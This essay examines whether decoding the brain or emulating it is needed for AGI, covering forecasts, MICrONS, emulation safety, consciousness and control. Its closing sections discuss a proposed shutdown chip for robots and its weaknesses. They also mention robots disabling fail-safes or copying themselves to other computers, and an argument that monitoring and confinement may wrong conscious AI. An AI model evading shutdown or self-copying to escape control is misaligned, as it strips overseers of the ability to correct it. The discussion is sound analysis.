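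If more data does not close that gap, the brain's rules for learning would be very useful to robot makers. Decoding the brain would reveal those rules, which is the best remaining argument for Kaku's giant step. But they are among the hardest things to measure in a living brain, so robot makers will probably have many years to find another solution first.

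## What a decoded brain would mean for artificial general intelligence

A humanlike robot needs a general intelligence to direct its body. Some futurists have long thought that copying the brain is the surest way to get one, because the brain already works and other approaches to AI might fail.

### The brain as an existence proof

Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, an account of a conference on the future of AI, describes two main routes to AI. Researchers such as Juergen Schmidhuber and Ben Goertzel wanted to design it from scratch, while Sandberg, Kurzweil and the philosopher David Chalmers talked about emulation. The account calls Kurzweil's case "in some sense an existence proof" for AI. The argument has four steps:

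1. Human brains are generally intelligent.
2. A brain is a physical system, and a large enough computer could reproduce whatever in it matters for intelligence.
3. An accurate enough copy of a brain would therefore be generally intelligent too.
4. Scanning, neuroscience and computing will keep improving until somebody can make such a copy.

The fourth step is the weakest, because nobody has emulated even a worm. But suppose all four are right. The argument then gives only the latest date by which AGI will arrive:

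T_AGI = min(T_emulation, T_other)

An emulation needs every stage of the work to finish, so its date is the latest of several. AGI needs only one route to succeed, so its date is the earliest. If e is the chance of a human emulation by some year, o is the chance of AGI by another route, and the two are independent, the chance of AGI by that year is:

1 − (1 − e)(1 − o)

The survey of neuroscientists implied roughly a 30% chance of a human brain emulation by 2100. If every other route to AGI were hopeless, that would also be the chance of AGI. If the other routes together had a 90% chance, emulation would raise the total to only 93%. The real gain is probably smaller, because if emulation succeeds by 2100, advanced AI will most likely have helped.

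A working emulation might not count as AGI if AGI means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, because no single person can do all of that work. A copy of a tax lawyer would have to retrain before it could design a bridge. A minimal emulation can omit plasticity, the brain's ability to change with experience, and without plasticity it could not retrain. Building AGI this way would therefore require either an emulation that can learn or copies of many different specialists.

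### AI without a decoded brain

Much of this argument is now out of date, because developers have built highly capable AI systems without needing a wiring map of a brain. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

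The designers of large neural networks borrowed from neuroscience, but mostly ideas that were already decades old. The artificial neuron, which adds up weighted inputs, dates from the 1940s. These ideas came from studying small numbers of cells, and engineers then found by experiment how to train very large networks of artificial neurons.

Few experts saw how well artificial neural networks would work. In a poll from 2012 and 2013, researchers chose the approaches they thought might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. According to PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 42% chose algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience, 39.6% chose artificial neural networks and 29% chose whole brain emulation. Only 170 of the 549 people invited replied, and two-thirds of those came from two conferences, so the poll is a poor guide to the whole field, but it does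 show that neural networks were not an obvious favourite even then.

AI in 2026 still falls short of AGI, and fixing its remaining weaknesses could require something only brains have. But the brain's role as an existence proof for general intelligence mattered most when people doubted that machines could do difficult intellectual work at all, and that doubt is now hard to defend.

### Which will come first

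Emulation will probably come after AGI. Forecasts based on markets and computing power put AGI in the 2030s. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, expected it within one to four years of early 2026. Schons's optimistic date for emulating a human brain is the late 2040s.

The expected gap between AGI and a human brain emulation depends on what counts as AGI. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116, only nine years before the neuroscientists' median for a human brain emulation. Someone who defines AGI as the full automation of labour could therefore expect AGI and the emulation at about the same time.

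A long pause in AI development could reverse the order. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine that AI causes a series of catastrophes in the late 2030s and governments ban any system more advanced than the best one of 2030. Emulation research continues because it does not break the ban. By 2080, scientists have emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys, and emulation has become the most promising path to AGI.

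The scenario is a thought experiment about ethics, and neither philosopher offers it as a forecast. For it to come true, the ban would have to last more than 40 years in every country that could build advanced AI, and regulators would have to allow emulation. Researchers would also have to work without the more powerful AI that could have sped them up.

Emulation could also come first if it proves far easier than it looks. At a meeting in Oxfordshire in May 2023, Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain preservation company, discussed uploading a human brain within five years. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports his proposal to scan every synapse within a year for less than $100 million. Three and a half years after the meeting, nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain.

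### Brainlike AI from partial knowledge

Partial knowledge of the brain could lead to a brainlike AI before anyone completes an emulation of the brain. An emulation has to get nearly everything right, while an AI designer can make use of a single good idea from unfinished research.

The Singularity Institute, a forerunner of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered this possibility at a two-day workshop after its 2011 Singularity Summit. According to Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser's *Singularity Summit 2011 Workshop Report* (2012), participants gave an 85% chance that "neuromorphic AI" (AI with a design partly copied from the brain, not neuromorphic chips) would arrive before brain emulation. They reasoned that emulation requires both understanding how the brain's components work and having the technology to reproduce them all, while the understanding alone might be enough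 to build neuromorphic AI.

The 85% figure is a group's judgement, with no model or data behind it, and the participants mostly studied the risks of AI, not the brain. Whether the prediction has come true depends partly on what counts as brain-inspired. Under a generous definition it has, because today's leading models are artificial neural networks. But those models did not come from research on emulation, which was the workshop's concern.

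However, an engineer could understand how neurons work and still not know how to combine billions of them into something intelligent, just as understanding transistors is not enough to explain a processor. Jonas and Kording had a complete map of a simple chip and still could not recover its design with the usual methods of neuroscience. If brains are similar, partial knowledge might yield few useful ideas until late in the project.

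Some projects mix the two routes. At the 2023 workshop, one group proposed "lo-fi" mouse uploads, which would start from video and audio of a mouse's whole life. Researchers would use machine learning to infer a network that behaves like that mouse, then compare it with a scan of the animal's brain. The group put the cost at around $10 million. If this worked, it would simulate one mouse without anyone fully understanding mouse brains.

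### What MICrONS did for machine learning

The United States has already paid for a test of whether brain maps improve AI. In 2016 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, launched Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), at a cost of about $100 million. Its teams were to record and map a cubic millimetre of cortex, work out how the circuits compute, and use the answers to design better learning algorithms. One hope was that these would learn from far fewer examples, as animals do.

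The programme did well in neuroscience, producing the map of mouse visual cortex and the recordings that go with it, but it produced much less in machine learning. The clearest machine learning result is probably *Learning from Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), in which Li, Brendel and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in mice that were looking at pictures. They then trained networks to classify images, penalising each network when it represented the similarities between images differently from the mouse neurons. The networks did about as well as ordinary ones on clean images and considerably better on noisy ones.

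This benefit is real, but it came from recordings of brain activity made available six years before the finished map was published. No leading AI model is known to use a learning rule found in the map. In 2017, a year after MICrONS began, a team mostly at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without drawing on any map of the cortex. AI has so far contributed more to MICrONS than MICrONS has to AI, since neural networks traced most of the map's neurons.

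The test was not entirely fair, because the map is mostly uncorrected, covers only a tiny part of one mouse's brain, and cannot show how learning changed the synapses. Researchers may still find something useful in it, but MICrONS counts against the idea that partial maps will quickly lead to brainlike AI, and it should lower confidence in the workshop's reasoning.

### Whether emulations would be safer

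Many people who worry about AI have hoped that emulations would arrive first, because they would start out with human values. The 2023 workshop's summary calls emulation a way to make software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer start to AGI. She gives three reasons:

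- Psychologists already know a lot about people, so developers could choose whom to emulate and design institutions that reward good behaviour.
- Emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would help them to monitor later, less humanlike AI.
- Fast emulations could do a great deal of thinking for each unit of computing power, so they might design the next AI from theory instead of brute force.

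Participants at the 2011 workshop that Salamon wrote up with Muehlhauser were less favourable, leaning very narrowly towards the view that speeding up emulation would increase the danger from AI. The two groups answered different questions, and both answers can be right. An emulation could be safer than other AI, while the research needed to build one could bring more dangerous AI sooner.

Human values also don't guarantee safety. People with ordinary brains have started wars and run dictatorships. They are usually limited by their need for other people's cooperation, but someone who could make a million loyal copies of himself would need much less of it. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of the most productive people, which would spread a few individuals' values and flaws very widely. Anyone who stole the file containing an emulation could also make copies of it.

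The first emulations might not think like the people they came from. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines can stop a person forming new memories without changing the brain's wiring, so a model with the right wiring but slightly wrong chemistry could behave like someone permanently drugged. Bradley and Saad's imaginary emulation, Emma, starts as an average of thousands of brain scans. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her thoughts resemble dreaming or psychosis, and her builders need another million or so to make her coherent. Those figures are invented, but any first attempt could plausibly involve trial and error on a damaged mind.

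Two of Salamon's three reasons depend on fast simulations, which are a long way off. The Fudan simulation would have to run about 650 to 1,200 times faster to reach ten times the speed of a human brain.

Cost is just as serious a problem. A human brain model needs 4,500 to 9,000 GPUs to have enough memory. If each GPU rents for $3 an hour, one emulation costs $13,500 to $27,000 an hour. For $13,500 an hour, a company could hire 100 human specialists at $135 an hour each.

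Using emulations to monitor other AI would be particularly expensive. A person reads about four words a second. If an AI system wrote 100 words a second, it would take 25 emulations running at human speed just to read its output, for at least $340,000 an hour. Jacob Cannell, a speaker at the 2023 workshop, argued that emulation is worth building as a source of labour only if it costs no more than AGI. At these prices it would cost far more, although cheaper hardware and a simplified brain model would both lower the cost.

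The strongest remaining case for emulation as a safety measure depends on the world having stopped building more advanced AI and having decades to spare. Foresight Institute wrote in 2023 that the strategy depended on AGI timelines not being "ultra-short", a similar condition that looks harder to meet now.

### Would such machines be conscious?

Kaku follows his prediction about robots with two further questions, the first of which is whether they would be conscious. *Today robots possess the intelligence of a beetle*, an extract from his book *The Future of Humanity*, discusses self-aware robots and his "space-time theory" of consciousness. In this theory, a creature is conscious to the extent that it uses feedback to model its place in the world, its relations with others and its own future. A robot could meet that standard without a decoded brain. Critics can reply that the theory describes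 a kind of intelligence and leaves out what it feels like to have it.

Researchers at the McGovern Institute disagree about whether a simulated brain could be conscious. Catherine Liang thinks whole brain emulation may become possible if consciousness depends mainly on how the brain is organised. Jasanoff doubts that anyone can reduce experience to simpler processes, as biologists have done with digestion. Caitlin Lienkaemper accepts that a very detailed simulation could in theory be conscious, but says scientists lack a theory good enough for them to trust a measurement of its consciousness.

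Chalmers argues that a faithful electronic emulation of a brain would be conscious. In his thought experiment, a surgeon replaces someone's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, so they still say they see red and feel pain. If their experience had faded, they would be completely wrong about their own mind despite reasoning correctly, which Chalmers finds implausible. The argument applies much less to a language model, which has no neuron-by-neuron match with anyone's brain.

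Experts drew a similar distinction when Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios*, surveyed them about "digital minds", meaning computer systems that have experiences and can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical person. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the experts thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience in principle. But the median respondent gave a 50% chance that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system, far higher than for any other type. The next most common answer was that nobody would ever create a digital mind.

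So the question may become urgent long before anyone decodes a brain, and for harder cases such as robots that run on language models, where the evidence is weaker. Robert Long, then at the Center for AI Safety, told the 2023 workshop that emulations are an easy case for moral concern because they resemble people so closely.

### What would stop them taking over?

Kaku's second question is how people would keep control. In a 2018 question-and-answer session on Reddit, he proposed putting a chip in robots' brains that shuts them off if they have "murderous thoughts", according to Pursuit's *Prominent Futurist Has A Chilling Prediction About Robots*.

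An off switch is easy to build, but the chip also has to recognise a murderous thought. In a robot with an emulated brain, it would have to distinguish a plan to kill someone from a memory of a crime novel. That requires knowing how the brain represents intentions, which a team that had copied a brain without understanding it would not know. Current robots run on artificial neural networks, which researchers can only partly interpret.

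The chip would also have to be very accurate. If it checked the robot's thoughts once a second and raised a false alarm once in a million checks, it would shut down a harmless robot about every 12 days. Making it less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more real threats. A chip in the robot's head also couldn't stop software that had already copied itself to another computer.

*Robots will need 'chipping' to stop murderous thoughts* (2018) quotes Kaku asking what happens centuries from now, when robots can get around even the best fail-safe, including the chip he proposes. He says people should then merge with them. That would mean giving up on controlling robots and hoping to share in their power. It also would not protect anyone who declines to merge, or anyone in the meantime if robots learn to disable the chip sooner than he expects.

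The two questions also interfere with each other. Bradley and Saad argue that the usual ways of making an AI safe, such as confining it, monitoring it and altering its goals, could seriously wrong a system that deserves moral consideration. A chip that shuts off a conscious robot when it detects forbidden thoughts would raise the same objection. They conclude that developers should delay building such systems until these problems are resolved. That conclusion would apply to an emulated human brain, however well its makers understood it.
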